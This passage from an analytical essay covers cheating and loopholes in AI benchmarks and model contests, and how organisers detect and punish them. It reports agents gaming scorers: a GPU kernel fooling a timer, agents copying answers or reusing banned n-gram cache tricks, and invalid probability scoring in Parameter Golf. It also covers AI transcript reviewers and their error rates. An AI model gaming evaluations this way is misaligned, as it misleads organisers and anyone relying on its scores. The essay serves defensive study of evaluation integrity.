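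Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The limit alone wouldn't be enough, since the best of three equal variants would still gain about nine points by luck. LMArena instead planned to mark a model's rating as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would gain about 17 points and avoid the label. Rating the chosen model only on votes cast after the choice would be simpler, because luck in the earlier votes wouldn't count, however many variants the company had tried.

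### Requiring a margin for a new record

Luck also affects contests in which entrants train a model, because the same program produces slightly different models from different random seeds (the numbers that set its random choices). In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error, which kept out trivial improvements. To keep out lucky ones, entrants also had to submit enough training runs to show an improvement of that size with *p* below 0.01, meaning that runs this good would occur less than 1% of the time if the true improvement were no more than 0.005 nats. The organisers waived the requirement for entries that only made existing methods run faster.

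The rules also warned entrants against trying thousands of seeds and reporting the best without saying so. A *p*-value can't detect this, because the calculation assumes that the entrant didn't select runs based on their results.

In practice the organisers accepted much weaker evidence. In April 2026 one organiser applied a cutoff of *p* < 0.25 (cocohearts, 2026, *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix*). An entrant defended the new top entry with six runs that averaged 1.06076 bits per byte, where lower is better, against an average of 1.06145 for the previous leader's three runs. The difference of 0.0007 was 1.27 times its standard error, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.13. This passed the looser cutoff but would have failed the written one, even though the entrant tested only for any improvement, not for the required margin. By the entrant's conversion, the gain was about 0.0015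 nats, less than a third of that margin. The *p*-value for the same entry on OpenAI's published leaderboard is 0.188, from a slightly different comparison.

The cutoff has a large effect when there are many entries. Of 100 entries exactly as good as the current record, about one would pass a test for any improvement with a cutoff of 0.01, and about 25 with a cutoff of 0.25. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions, many of them small changes to the top entries, and most submitters mentioned using coding agents. The organisers probably relaxed the cutoff because improvements had become too small to meet the original rule, but by then an entry could take the record by luck.

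Selective submission came up again at the end, when one entrant filed six variants minutes before the deadline and closed five of them once the results were in. Another competitor objected that this was selection after the fact. In the discussion under *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026), the entrant gave technical reasons for closing the five and argued that six variants were too few to produce a winner by chance. The organisers kept the remaining entry, which finished first.

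When margins are this narrow, trying six variants may be enough to win by luck. In the April comparison, the new entry's runs had a standard deviation of about 0.0009 bits per byte, so the average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The best of six equally good variants would gain about 0.0007 from luck, as much as the April entry's lead. An organiser can remove that advantage by retraining the chosen entry with new seeds and ranking it only on those runs.

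## How should breaches be detected, judged and punished?

Sealed environments and limits on attempts prevent some cheating, but the organiser has to find the rest by examining entries. Most contests receive far more entries than people can read, so the organiser can run quick checks on every entry and save the slower ones for entries that look suspicious.

### Checks on code and timing

In a static check, a program reads an entry without running it. For the date problem, it could search for the twenty expected answers or for a long series of "if" statements. Settings are even easier to check. OpenBlock's first Terminal-Bench submission gave its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that this lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. A program comparing each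 limit with the official one would have found the 78 differences.

Static checks find only the patterns somebody thought to look for. An agent could store the twenty answers as one encoded string, and a search for dates would miss them. The search for "if" statements might also flag a legitimate program that handles each month separately.

Another cheap check asks whether a score is physically possible. kernelboard (2026), a site for contests in writing fast graphics-processor kernels, describes an agent's entry that fooled the timer. The scorer timed 15 problems together and divided the total by 15. The entry solved all 15 in a single launch, so it paid the fixed cost of starting a kernel once instead of 15 times. These are the times in microseconds for the three cases where it used the trick:

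| Test case | Honest time | Time the scorer recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 4.8 |

In a separate experiment, the kernel took about 19.5 microseconds even with almost nothing to compute. A launch for each problem could hardly have taken as little as 4.8 microseconds, so an automatic check for times below a set minimum would have caught the entry without anyone reading its code.

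The minimum needs a generous margin, though, because the honest time in case 4 is slightly below 19.5 microseconds and a limit set there would have rejected honest work. A limit of 10 microseconds would accept all the honest times and catch the exploit in cases 3 and 4. It would miss case 2, where the false time looks reasonable.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of program, adds checks while the entry runs. It repeats the correctness test with random inputs and clears the processor's cache before each timed run, which makes stored results less useful. An AI judge also reads every entry's code before it runs, looking for tricks too varied for fixed rules to catch.

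### Building an AI reviewer

An agent can submit a correct program that it copied from the internet. Nothing in the code or the timing would reveal this, so the organiser has to check the transcript. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a run can use 100 million tokens or more on a single task. At roughly three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read that much, or 50 hours if they could skip 99% of it.

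CAISI therefore has AI models read transcripts first. Its first AI reviewers were deliberately over-strict and might flag every internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the criteria. Starting strict makes sense because a person can see a false alarm and correct the rule behind it, but nobody looks at a case the reviewer missed.

The first reviewers also struggled to work out from a transcript whether the agent had passed the task, so CAISI told them. It also gave them the intended solution, such as the official repair for a bug or a write-up of a hacking puzzle, so that they could flag any success that took a different route. Reviewers without the solution had often mistaken legitimate discoveries of the hidden strings in hacking puzzles for shortcuts, because the strings can be in all sorts of places.

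An agent might solve a task in an unexpected way without cheating, such as by calculating the days between two dates with a formula the organiser had never seen. CAISI therefore also gave its reviewers examples, written for each benchmark, of what they should and shouldn't flag. Several models review each transcript, which reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes and gives a rough measure of confidence. The reviewers cite message numbers so that a person can find the evidence quickly, and CAISI keeps the human verdicts to test later versions of the reviewers.

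*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from AISI, CAISI and METR, sets out a similar method. It recommends asking the reviewer to explain its reasoning before giving a grade and to quote the relevant passage, because reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Some reviewers start doing the task instead of grading it. The organiser should also have people check a sample of transcripts that the reviewer didn't flag, and test the whole system again after switching to a different model.

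### How accurate AI reviewers are

Mohl and colleagues compared AI reviewers with human graders on several public benchmarks. In one test, the AI reviewers looked for runs in which the agent had access to the answer or to information that made the intended work unnecessary. They scanned 1,081 transcripts, and people graded 333 of them. The last column below is calculated from the paper's F1 scores, which combine the share of problems found with the share of flags that were right.

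| Reviewer | Problems found | Sound transcripts cleared | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | about 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | about 62% |
| Either one flags | 75% | 80% | about 36% |
| Average of both grades, rounded down | 39% | 96% | about 66% |

An organiser can use two reviewers to miss fewer problems or to raise fewer false alarms, but these combinations didn't achieve both. The figures may also make the AI reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because the human graders could see what the AI reviewers had written, which Dubois and colleagues advise against. But Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximise their reviewers' performance, and a system tuned to one benchmark could do better.

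A reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to find. Dubois and colleagues built one to detect agents that refused to attempt a hacking task, and it had an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for GPT-5.4 in the test above. An agent that refuses usually says so, but detecting a leaked answer requires knowing what the agent was supposed to find out for itself. On CVE-Bench, where the task is to attack software, the reviewers flagged nearly every transcript.

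Some of these cases are hard for people to judge too. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a secret key and wrote that it was known to be "Dtale", apparently from memory. A human expert on that software might also know the key. The human grader and both AI reviewers marked this as a possible but not a clear violation. The organiser had never decided whether remembered facts about a target were allowed, so more careful reading wouldn't have settled the question.

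A reviewer that reads one transcript at a time can also miss cheating built into a harness. If the harness gives the model notes containing the answer, the model may read them and carry on, and the run looks like ordinary work. Meerkat, the tool Stein, Brown and colleagues used to audit Cybench, groups similar transcripts and has an agent investigate the groups. It can therefore detect patterns that appear only across many runs. The audit found harnesses that passed answers to the model. ForgeCode's notes on Terminal-Bench also gave the model answers.

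AISI warns that its combination of AI monitoring and manual review of transcripts may become less effective as models grow more capable. Commands and file changes are better evidence than a model's reasoning or its own account of what it did, because the harness records them whether or not the model mentions them. But long lists of commands are tiring to check. *Transect* (2026) describes software that turns a transcript into a summary of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages, so that a human reviewer can go straight to a doubtful step.

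### KernelGuard's results in live contests

KernelGuard combines several of these methods in contests for graphics-processor kernels. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes fixed rules written by experts, conservative limits on what the hardware can do, and an AI judge that investigates with tools. When the judge is highly confident that it has found a new trick, the team turns the finding into a fixed rule, so catching the trick again takes almost no effort. People can also inspect a fixed rule more easily than a model's judgement. The software has a stricter setting that flags more entries for review, and it can compare its rules with earlier human verdicts.

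The team introduced the system during three live contests for AMD processors, which received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Exploits appeared in 4,889 of the 141,800 submissions made before the system was introduced (3.45%) and in 152 of the 40,998 made afterwards (0.37%). At the earlier rate, about 1,400 of the later submissions would have used exploits.

A drop that large is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of it KernelGuard caused. By the second count, the contests were further along, and the people who cheated most may have left or run out of ideas. The figures count submissions, not entrants, so a few agents that resubmitted the same trick hundreds of times could account for much of the first number. Some entrants may also have found exploits that KernelGuard doesn't recognize, and the second count would miss these if it relies on the same checks.

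Switching the system on in one contest and leaving it off in a similar one would help separate these explanations. People could look for missed exploits by reading a random sample of the entries that passed. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 clean transcripts are enough to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with reasonable confidence, if the readers notice 80% of violations. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate of 0.37% takes about 1,000, so an organiser who reads fifty entries and finds nothing has learned very little about rare cheating.

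### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a contest receives 10,000 entries, and the organiser has a detector that catches 95% of cheating entries and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. That is much better than any reviewer in the earlier table. The columns below use cheating rates of 3% and 0.37%, close to the two rates in the KernelGuard contests.

| | 3% cheat | 0.37% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating entries | 300 | 37 |
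| Cheating entries flagged | 285 | 35 |
| Honest entries flagged | 194 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 59.5% | 15% |

The detector works equally well in both columns, but the second has far fewer cheats to find and slightly more honest entries to flag by mistake. An organiser who deters cheating but keeps disqualifying flagged entrants automatically will mostly punish honest people. For 95% of flags to be correct at the lower rate of cheating, the detector could wrongly flag only about two of the 9,963 honest entries.

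Human review helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. At the lower rate, the organiser would disqualify about 32 cheats and 10 honest entrants. The real result could easily be worse, because this calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and unusual but honest code may look suspicious to both.

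Frequent entrants are more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. If each honest submission has an independent 2% chance of a false flag, someone who submits 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one, so a single flag on such a competitor is almost no evidence of cheating by itself.

When violations are rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators find them with AI review and discard them by hand. If violations are common across a benchmark, it suggests that evaluators might add an AI judge to the scorer and fail the violating runs automatically. This advice fits the arithmetic above, because a larger share of the judge's flags will be right when violations are common.

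### Reasons and appeals

*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* is an entrant's account of a false accusation in a METR challenge. The task was to write a fast GPU kernel, and Claude reviewed entries for reward hacking. The entrant added a standard setting meant to reduce delays in fetching data. The program passed the correctness tests, and Claude judged it legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking. The system then flagged the entry for reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard.

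The entry was slightly slower than the entrant's own unmodified version, processing about 423,000 numbers a second compared with about 430,000. The account doesn't establish what caused the mistaken verdict, but the software may have searched the review for the words "reward hacking" and found them in the sentence that cleared the entry. The entrant could report the mistake convincingly because the system had displayed the review next to the verdict, which gave him something specific to dispute.

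Giving reasons for a decision also lets other people check it. In March 2026, an organiser of the programming site Codeforces who posts as Vladosiya explained why the site had upheld a ban for suspected AI use. He admitted that "we cannot have absolute proof", since the organisers see only the submitted code and not private chats. The evidence included very fast solutions, inconsistent spacing, pointless changes to variable names, and older violations such as second accounts.

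A commenter noticed that one pair of older submissions didn't support the accusation, and Vladosiya replaced it with another pair. A friend who had defended the competitor read the evidence and reluctantly accepted the ban. Another reader objected that cheats could learn from the explanation what to avoid. An organiser can reduce this risk by giving the accused the full evidence and the public a shorter version.

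When organisers remove an entry without giving reasons, other competitors can't tell whether it broke the rules. In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest on AIcrowd, two leading entries had errors lower than any published method could explain, and they disappeared from the public leaderboard in the final rescoring. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's review of the methods, reports that they were "removed, not explained". Unlike an impossibly fast kernel, which breaks a physical limit, an unexplained low error could come from a cheat, a fault in the scorer or a real discovery, and the remaining entrants couldn't tell which.

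Publishing the reasons for a decision is very different from publishing suspicions before anyone has ruled on them. In *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended. He had repeatedly published statistics that linked named players to suspected cheating. A majority of the three-member panel found the accusations unjustified, because nobody had scientifically validated his method and he hadn't used the federation's confidential reporting procedure. The majority also found that at least one player had suffered panic attacks. The chairman disagreed about the accusations, arguing that publishing statistics doesn't in itself accuse anyone, and the ruling includes his dissent. Kramnik was given 21 days to appeal.

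An organiser can also explain a decision without naming anyone. The World Cube Association's *WDC Report on a Case of Cheating* gives the reasons for banning a record-holding puzzle solver for two and a half years, but withholds the competitor's name because of their age. The committee let the competitor submit video of past results and struck out every result it couldn't confirm as valid.

That standard is demanding for keeping a result and would be unfair for imposing a ban. A competitor who had merely lost an old video might deserve to lose the result, but not years of competition. An organiser can remove a seriously doubtful score but require much stronger evidence before punishing the entrant.

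The person who made the first decision shouldn't decide the appeal. *Cheating*, an account of moderation on the chess site Lichess, explains that only about a tenth of moderators handle appeals and they can't rule on bans they issued themselves. It also mentions players who got their accounts back on appeal. A small contest may have only one organiser who understands the scorer, but it could ask someone from another contest to read the evidence.

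### Terminal-Bench's penalties

Terminal-Bench's 2026 policy sets different penalties for models and entrants. If a model uses an exploit, that attempt scores zero and the rest of the submission still counts. If the entrant cheats, the organisers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the organization may enter again.

Entrants must supply transcripts for every attempt that passes. An AI judge reads them all, and entrants can challenge its findings. The organisers also promised to publish the judge so that entrants could check their own submissions first. This protects honest entrants from surprises, but it also lets dishonest ones revise their transcripts or harness until the judge finds nothing. Keeping one additional check private would make such revisions less useful.

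The organisers have taken entrants' explanations into account. They believed that OpenBlock had changed the time limits in good faith, so they clarified the rule and replaced its score with a footnote until it resubmitted. They removed OpenBlock from the leaderboard over the encrypted solutions, and the company apologised publicly. They also removed QuantFlow for uploading the tests. Copying an extra folder by accident is much easier than encrypting answers by accident, and the organisers accepted QuantFlow's explanation enough to invite a new submission.

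The difference in penalties is fair, but a zero may do little to discourage exploits. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks and tries to cheat on the other 40. If the judge catches 70% of those attempts, 12 get through and the agent scores 72. The 28 caught attempts don't lower its score, since it would have failed those tasks anyway. Deducting half a point for each caught exploit would turn the gain of 12 points into a loss of two. But it would also make false flags more harmful, because a wrongly flagged honest pass would lose one and a half points instead of one.

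### Whom a penalty can deter

Cheating isn't worthwhile for someone who weighs gains against losses if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. The penalty includes losing whatever the cheating won. For example, an entrant might have no hope of winning a $10,000 prize honestly but be certain to win it by cheating. If the chance of detection is 60%, the total penalty has to exceed $10,000 / 0.6, or about $16,700. Taking back the prize covers $10,000 of this, so she has to expect another penalty worth at least $6,700 if caught, such as a fine, a ban or damage to her reputation.

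At a 5% chance of detection, the total has to exceed $200,000. Few contests could impose that, and imposing it on someone by mistake would be appalling. Better detection is therefore usually worth more than harsher penalties, provided it doesn't also produce many more false accusations. The PetFinder trick was discovered only because another competitor happened to work with the code months later, so anyone considering a similar trick might reasonably have expected to get away with it.

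Bans also depend on knowing who the competitor is. An anonymous competitor can open another account, whereas a company that sells an agent under its own name risks losing customers. Checking the identity of prize-winners takes little effort because there are few of them, but it won't stop someone who only wants a high rating.

An agent usually has no money or career to lose, and it may keep no memory of the contest after the run ends. A ban imposed a week later can't change what it did. An agent can respond to a threat in its instructions, as many of Dreadnode's agents did, but the effect depends on how its developer trained it and whether it treats the warning as credible.

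The penalty can still influence the entrant, who chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to submit. If the only consequence of an exploit is a zero on a task her agent would have failed anyway, she has little reason to read the transcripts. An organiser could give her a reason by suspending the whole submission when more than, say, 5% of its passing attempts turn out to be exploits, and letting her resubmit once she has fixed the problem. She might add a check to the harness, block the website the agent copied from or switch to a model that cheats less.

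## How should rules change when a loophole appears mid-contest?

Entrants often find loopholes during a contest. The organiser can then write a rule to close the loophole, but also has to decide whether the rule applies to entries already on the leaderboard. OpenAI faced this decision repeatedly during Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026.

### The task and its measure

Entrants trained a small language model. The training code and compressed model together had to fit into 16 million bytes. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, with another ten minutes for evaluation. More than 1,000 people took part, most of them with coding agents. They posted their entries on GitHub, where anyone could read and discuss them. An entry that claimed a new best score usually had a title beginning with "Record".

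A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model pays a cost of −log₂ *p* bits. That is 0 bits for a token it was certain of, 1 bit at a probability of one half and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The score is the total cost divided by the length of the text:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p*(token *k*, given the tokens before it) / number of bytes in the text

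Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets the contest compare models that split text into tokens differently, according to the documentation site Mintlify. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 and the final record was 1.0565, according to *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest by participant leon2k2k2k.

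Disputes were likely because entrants had a copy of the validation text (the web pages on which OpenAI scored the models) and could rewrite the code that calculated the score. Mintlify's version of the contest's FAQ encouraged "creative evaluation strategies" but reserved a right to disqualify runs "not in the spirit of the challenge". Under the formal terms from OpenAI (2026), entrants accepted its decisions as final and gave up any right to claim that the rules were ambiguous. The terms therefore let OpenAI settle disputes almost however it liked, but did not help entrants predict its decisions.

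### Learning from the text before predicting it

The rules let a model keep learning during evaluation, but only from text it had already been scored on. If a web page repeats an unusual surname, the model receives the full penalty for predicting it poorly the first time, but can then learn the name and predict it better the second time. This is fair because a model in ordinary use could do the same.

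Some entrants trained on the whole validation text several times before reporting their scores. Maine (2026) found in *Parameter Golf* that ten passes improved the score by 0.059, about a third of the improvement the whole contest achieved by honest means. By 24 March the organisers had banned this and closed nearly every entry scoring below about 1.10. By Maine's account, his own entry rose from ninth to the top five overnight.

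A subtler version came from Sarimsaljook (2026), in *Record*. The program went through the text three times, learning in a different order each time, and kept the best of the three scores for each token. Sarimsaljook argued that every pass predicted each token before learning from it, that no rule required a single pass, and that evaluation methods were "unrestricted" under the rules. Another entrant objected that a program could just as well submit a prediction for every possible token and keep whichever turned out right. Sarimsaljook replied that the entrant had misunderstood the measure, since a model can score well only by giving the correct token a high probability.

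A fair coin shows why that reply fails. A valid predictor that gives heads and tails 0.5 each has a loss of 1 bit per toss. Now take two bad predictors, one that always gives heads 0.9 and one that always gives tails 0.9. Both are valid, and each has an average loss of about 1.74 bits per toss. But if a scorer looks at each toss and then picks the better predictor, the loss is only 0.15 bits every time. The scorer credits whichever side comes up with 0.9, so its probabilities sum to 1.8 instead of 1. It predicts nothing, because nobody can tell which predictor to use without seeing the toss. Recording the choice would take another bit per toss, which brings the true loss to 1.15 bits.

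OpenAI closed the entry around 24 March, calling it "the same as training on the eval set". Two days later, himanshudongre (2026), in *Record*, defended an entry designed to avoid that objection. The program built a table of word sequences on a first pass through the text, then used the finished table to rescore the early parts. It didn't change the model or choose between scores. Its claimed score was 0.1434.

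The entrant compared the second pass to rereading the first chapter of a book after finishing it, called it a grey area and asked for an official ruling. Another participant agreed that the rules didn't explicitly address several passes. OpenAI closed the entry because the second pass scored tokens the program had already learned from. I think that was right, since a table built from the whole text contains the answers for the early parts. But the entrant had disclosed the method and had a reasonable argument.

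### Tables that made any answer look likely

Tables of this kind, called n-gram caches, record which token followed each short sequence of earlier tokens. If "conditions" has always followed "terms and", the program can raise the probability of "conditions" next time. On 25 March, lukacf (2026), in *Record*, reported that an AI agent had developed such a cache in a single session of 12 experiments. It scored 1.024, compared with the official record of 1.1194. The next day, RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, claimed 0.1003, which would mean compressing ordinary web pages to an eightieth of their size.

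The fault was in how the programs stored the counts. To save memory, they used a hash table, which assigns each sequence to one of a fixed number of slots. Unrelated sequences can share a slot, and their counts are then added together. The programs also looked up only the slot for the earlier tokens followed by the correct next token.

Suppose the program has seen the earlier tokens ten times, and the table is so crowded that a typical slot holds nine counts from unrelated sequences. The program reads nine, divides by ten and assigns the correct token a probability of 0.9. It would have read about nine for any of the 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary, so the probabilities sum to about 920. The program's loss is 0.15 bits, as in the coin example, and again it has predicted nothing. If it divided by the total of all 1,024 slots instead, each token would get a probability of about 1 in 1,024, and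 the loss would be 10 bits.

*Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) applied that correction to an entry that had claimed a score of 0.3922. The corrected score was 1.5134, worse than the 1.1474 the same model scored without the table. The original entrant had also found the mistake, agreed that the whole gain came from shared slots, and withdrew the entry.

OpenAI ruled against these caches on 27 March. It explained to RoyiRa that they "do not renormalize correctly" and that they look ahead to the correct token. Volunteer reviewers counted more than 15 entries closed under this ruling by 11 April. OpenAI also suggested a legal alternative that calculates probabilities for the whole vocabulary from the earlier tokens alone. The final record included one properly built n-gram component.

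Several entries made the same mistake in April without a hash table. They combined a language model with PPM-D, an older compression method that works on single bytes, so they had to divide each token's probability among its bytes. For a two-byte token, they gave each byte the square root of the token's probability. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k gives an example with three possible tokens. Two are two-byte tokens that begin with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each, and the third is the single byte "b" with a probability of 0.5. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so "a" gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and "b" gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

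With this scoring, PPM-D seemed to improve a model's score from 1.083 to 1.032, but it actually worsened the score to 1.121 when the probabilities were valid. The person who reported this had submitted one of the faulty entries. A ban on hashed caches did not obviously cover PPM-D, but a rule that probabilities must sum to 1 would have covered both.

### Fitting corrections to the tokens being scored

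In early April, entrants began using a technique called SLOT, which leaves the model unchanged but adds a small set of adjustable corrections to its predictions. For each stretch of text, the program tunes the corrections until the model predicts that stretch better, then scores the model on the same stretch.

In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes using 1,536 corrections for every 96 tokens. The score improved from 0.8637 with 24 rounds of tuning to 0.7406 with 48 and 0.6633 in a single run with 64. AI models Maio consulted had predicted that the gains would soon level off, but the gains continued, as one would expect if the program were memorizing the answers. Maio suspected memorization and decided that the 64-round version was too aggressive to submit.

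Participants devised a check for it called the flip test. They changed one of the tokens to be predicted and checked whether the predictions at other positions in the stretch changed. Later predictions may change, because the model has received the altered token by then, but earlier ones must not. An entry by resouer (2026) that had scored 0.9300 failed the test every time, and resouer withdrew it on 5 April in favour of a version tuned only on text already scored. Other entrants asked OpenAI whether that version was allowed. On 11 April volunteer reviewers were still putting some SLOT entries on hold until OpenAI answered.

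Another entrant, AjAnubolu, moved the learning to an earlier stage. The program in *Record* trained a model on the full validation text 21 times, then froze and compressed it before scoring, and reached 1.0429. A participant who had built on this entry argued that a frozen model doesn't learn during evaluation. The objection is that the model had already learned the answers, which AjAnubolu largely conceded. In April, both sides asked OpenAI for a decision. By April 29, the day before the contest closed, nobody from OpenAI had replied in that discussion.

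### The conditions participants wrote

In a GitHub discussion, Issue 1017, participants eventually drew up four conditions for a valid score. The table lists them alongside OpenAI's decisions.

| Condition | What it requires | Official decisions that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | A prediction depends only on the submitted program and earlier tokens | Ruling on hashed caches |
| Valid probabilities | The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 | Ruling on hashed caches |
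| Score before learning | The program fixes a token's score before learning from it | Ban on training on unscored validation text |
| Single pass | The program scores each token once | Closure of the three-pass and two-pass entries |

OpenAI applied all four principles, but case by case. GitHub's sequential numbering implies that Issue 1017 was opened on or after 27 March, by which time OpenAI had already made most of these decisions. None of the closing comments on the entries by Sarimsaljook, himanshudongre and RoyiRa cites the list. In its retrospective, OpenAI does praise an entry that scored each part of the text before learning from it, and calls the method valid under the rules.

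The list was more useful than the separate decisions because it described a valid score, whatever technique produced it. It covers PPM-D and SLOT, which became popular after the March rulings. An engineer can also turn most of it into automatic tests. A program can add up the probabilities at a few thousand random positions and run the flip test at a few thousand more. OpenAI could have run both checks on every entry from the day it ruled on hashed caches.

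Taking the scoring away from entrants would be safer still. OpenAI's program could collect all the model's probabilities for the next token, check their sum and only then reveal the token. But language models are fast partly because they process a long stretch of text at once. Revealing one token at a time would probably make a ten-minute evaluation impossible, so random checks are a reasonable compromise.

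### How invalid entries spread

A loophole is worth closing quickly because other entrants copy it. OpenAI found that when an invalid entry got an unusually strong score, other participants' agents sometimes copied the idea and kept pursuing it. Discussions on GitHub show that another entrant added the cache described by lukacf to a different program on the same day the cache appeared.

Copying also continued after the ruling. On 28 March, an entrant and Anthropic's Claude described RoyiRa's method as "legal" in notes they wrote together. On 16 April, nearly three weeks after the ruling, another entrant and Claude announced lukacf's method as a breakthrough in their notes. They also called it legal, but warned that it "may be ruled against spirit of competition later" and recommended keeping a clean entry as a backup.

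It's easy to see how they missed the decision, because OpenAI had announced it in a comment on somebody else's entry and lukacf's entry was still marked as open. An agent that reads the best-scoring entries for ideas would find the method but not the decision. Organisers should put each decision in the main rules file, with a date, and add a notice to every affected entry, since those are the pages agents read.

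OpenAI couldn't inspect every entry by hand when hundreds arrived in a day, so it built an internal bot from its coding agent, Codex, to read new entries and flag some for people to review. Volunteers built tools to help participants check entries before submitting them.

The volunteers' software made some serious mistakes. It reported that AnirudhRahul's correction, which was entirely about an n-gram cache, contained no such cache, and it recommended accepting the correction. An entry by deborahnelson8788726 (2026), in *Record*, showed a verdict of "looks clean" beside a score of 0.658 and was later closed. A crude check of the score would have been more reliable in these cases. The official record improved by only 0.17 in six weeks, so OpenAI could have held back any entry that beat the record by more than 0.05 until a person had read the code.

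That check would have missed the last mistake of the contest. On 30 April, several entries claimed scores as low as 1.043, when the best valid score was 1.0576. The validation text consisted of documents 0 to 49,999, so training should have started at document 50,000. A widely copied script started at 10,000 by default, so the models had trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 documents used to score them. leon2k2k2k reports that most of the entrants had inherited the script without knowing about the fault. Somebody had fixed it eight days earlier, but it returned the same day. OpenAI disqualified the affected entries, and an entry with clean data took the record in the final hours.

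### When a ruling should apply to old entries

Maio calls the decision of 27 March a "rug pull". The day before, Maio had a score of 0.9642 from an n-gram cache and five dollars left to spend on computing. OpenAI hadn't updated its official leaderboard since 19 March, so entrants couldn't easily tell where they stood before or after the ruling. A volunteer reviewer later classed the cache's code as clean, although it seemed to take about 15 minutes to run, which is over the limit. If so, the entry's problem was its running time, not the problem OpenAI had announced.

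These complaints deserve sympathy, but leaving old entries in place would have been worse. A new record has to beat the previous one, so if RoyiRa's 0.1003 had stayed on the leaderboard, no valid entry could ever have led. Participants like Maine, who had submitted only valid entries, would have ranked below people who had submitted invalid ones. Closing loopholes only for future entries also rewards whoever exploits them first and encourages everyone else to do the same before the organiser notices.

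It matters whether the organiser is correcting a score or changing what entrants may do. The rules always defined the score as bits per byte, and probabilities that sum to 920 don't produce a valid bits-per-byte figure. Removing such a score applies the original rule, even if nobody had spelled out the consequences. So does removing the scores of models that had accidentally trained on the validation text.

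Suppose instead that OpenAI had decided in April that models could no longer learn from text they had already been scored on. That change should apply only to new entries, because scores obtained that way were accurate, the rules had expressly allowed the method, and many entrants had built on it. The organiser could list the old entries separately, so that later entrants don't have to beat them without the banned method.

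Two-pass rescoring was harder to classify at the time because the rules didn't clearly allow or exclude it. As with the team that lost first place in Facebook's deepfake contest, it would be fair to remove the score but offer some compensation, such as new computing credits. This would have been easy to arrange, since OpenAI was already giving participants credits through a sponsor that provided $1 million of computing.

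Delay can cost entrants more than a retroactive ruling does. Maio paid $21.52 an hour for eight H100s, and a single entry takes an hour of computing if the entrant trains and evaluates a model three times at ten minutes for each step, not counting experiments. OpenAI ruled on hashed caches within days of the first big scores, which limited the waste. The question about AjAnubolu's method went unanswered for ten days near the end of the contest, while others kept building on the method. An organiser who needs time to decide can immediately announce that entries using a method are on hold, so that entrants can choose whether to risk more money on it.

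### SPEC's dated versions

SPEC, the processor benchmark consortium, has a more orderly procedure. For its CPU2006 benchmarks, SPEC (2006) requires testers to follow the version of the rules posted on the day of their test. The document begins with a dated list of changes, and SPEC announces a transition period for substantial changes so that testers can adapt. A tester can therefore tell exactly which rules applied to a result, even years later.

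When a question comes up, testers first try to settle it from the specific rules. If those rules contradict each other, don't cover it or have become obsolete, testers turn to an opening section on the benchmark's purpose. They also notify the responsible committee, which may issue a ruling and then amend the text so that the question doesn't come up again. OpenAI also made rulings, but participants had to do much of the work of turning them into general rules.

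But SPEC also acts on past results. It can require a new test if a tester seems to have broken the rules, and it can ask for retesting when it changes the set of benchmarks. This is close to the distinction between correcting scores and changing what contestants may do. SPEC's 2024 ruling on Intel's compiler likewise covered results it had already published.

SPEC's timetable would be too slow for a six-week contest. Its CPU2006 rules list two revisions in the five years after their release, while Parameter Golf had two major disputes in its first ten days. The organizers of a short contest can still number and date its rules, record every change and give entrants two days' notice of a new restriction. OpenAI could have done this in the file that already held Parameter Golf's rules.

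### A contest that rewards loopholes

By contrast, the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, in which programmers compete to write strange and unreadable C programs, invites entrants to exploit loopholes in its rules. According to its *29th International Obfuscated C Code Contest Official Guidelines* (2025), the judges know that the rules have holes and sometimes give a prize for the best or worst abuse. An abuse may lead to a rule change, but only for future contests, and the judges try to make the change as small as possible. They even leave some holes open on purpose or add new ones.

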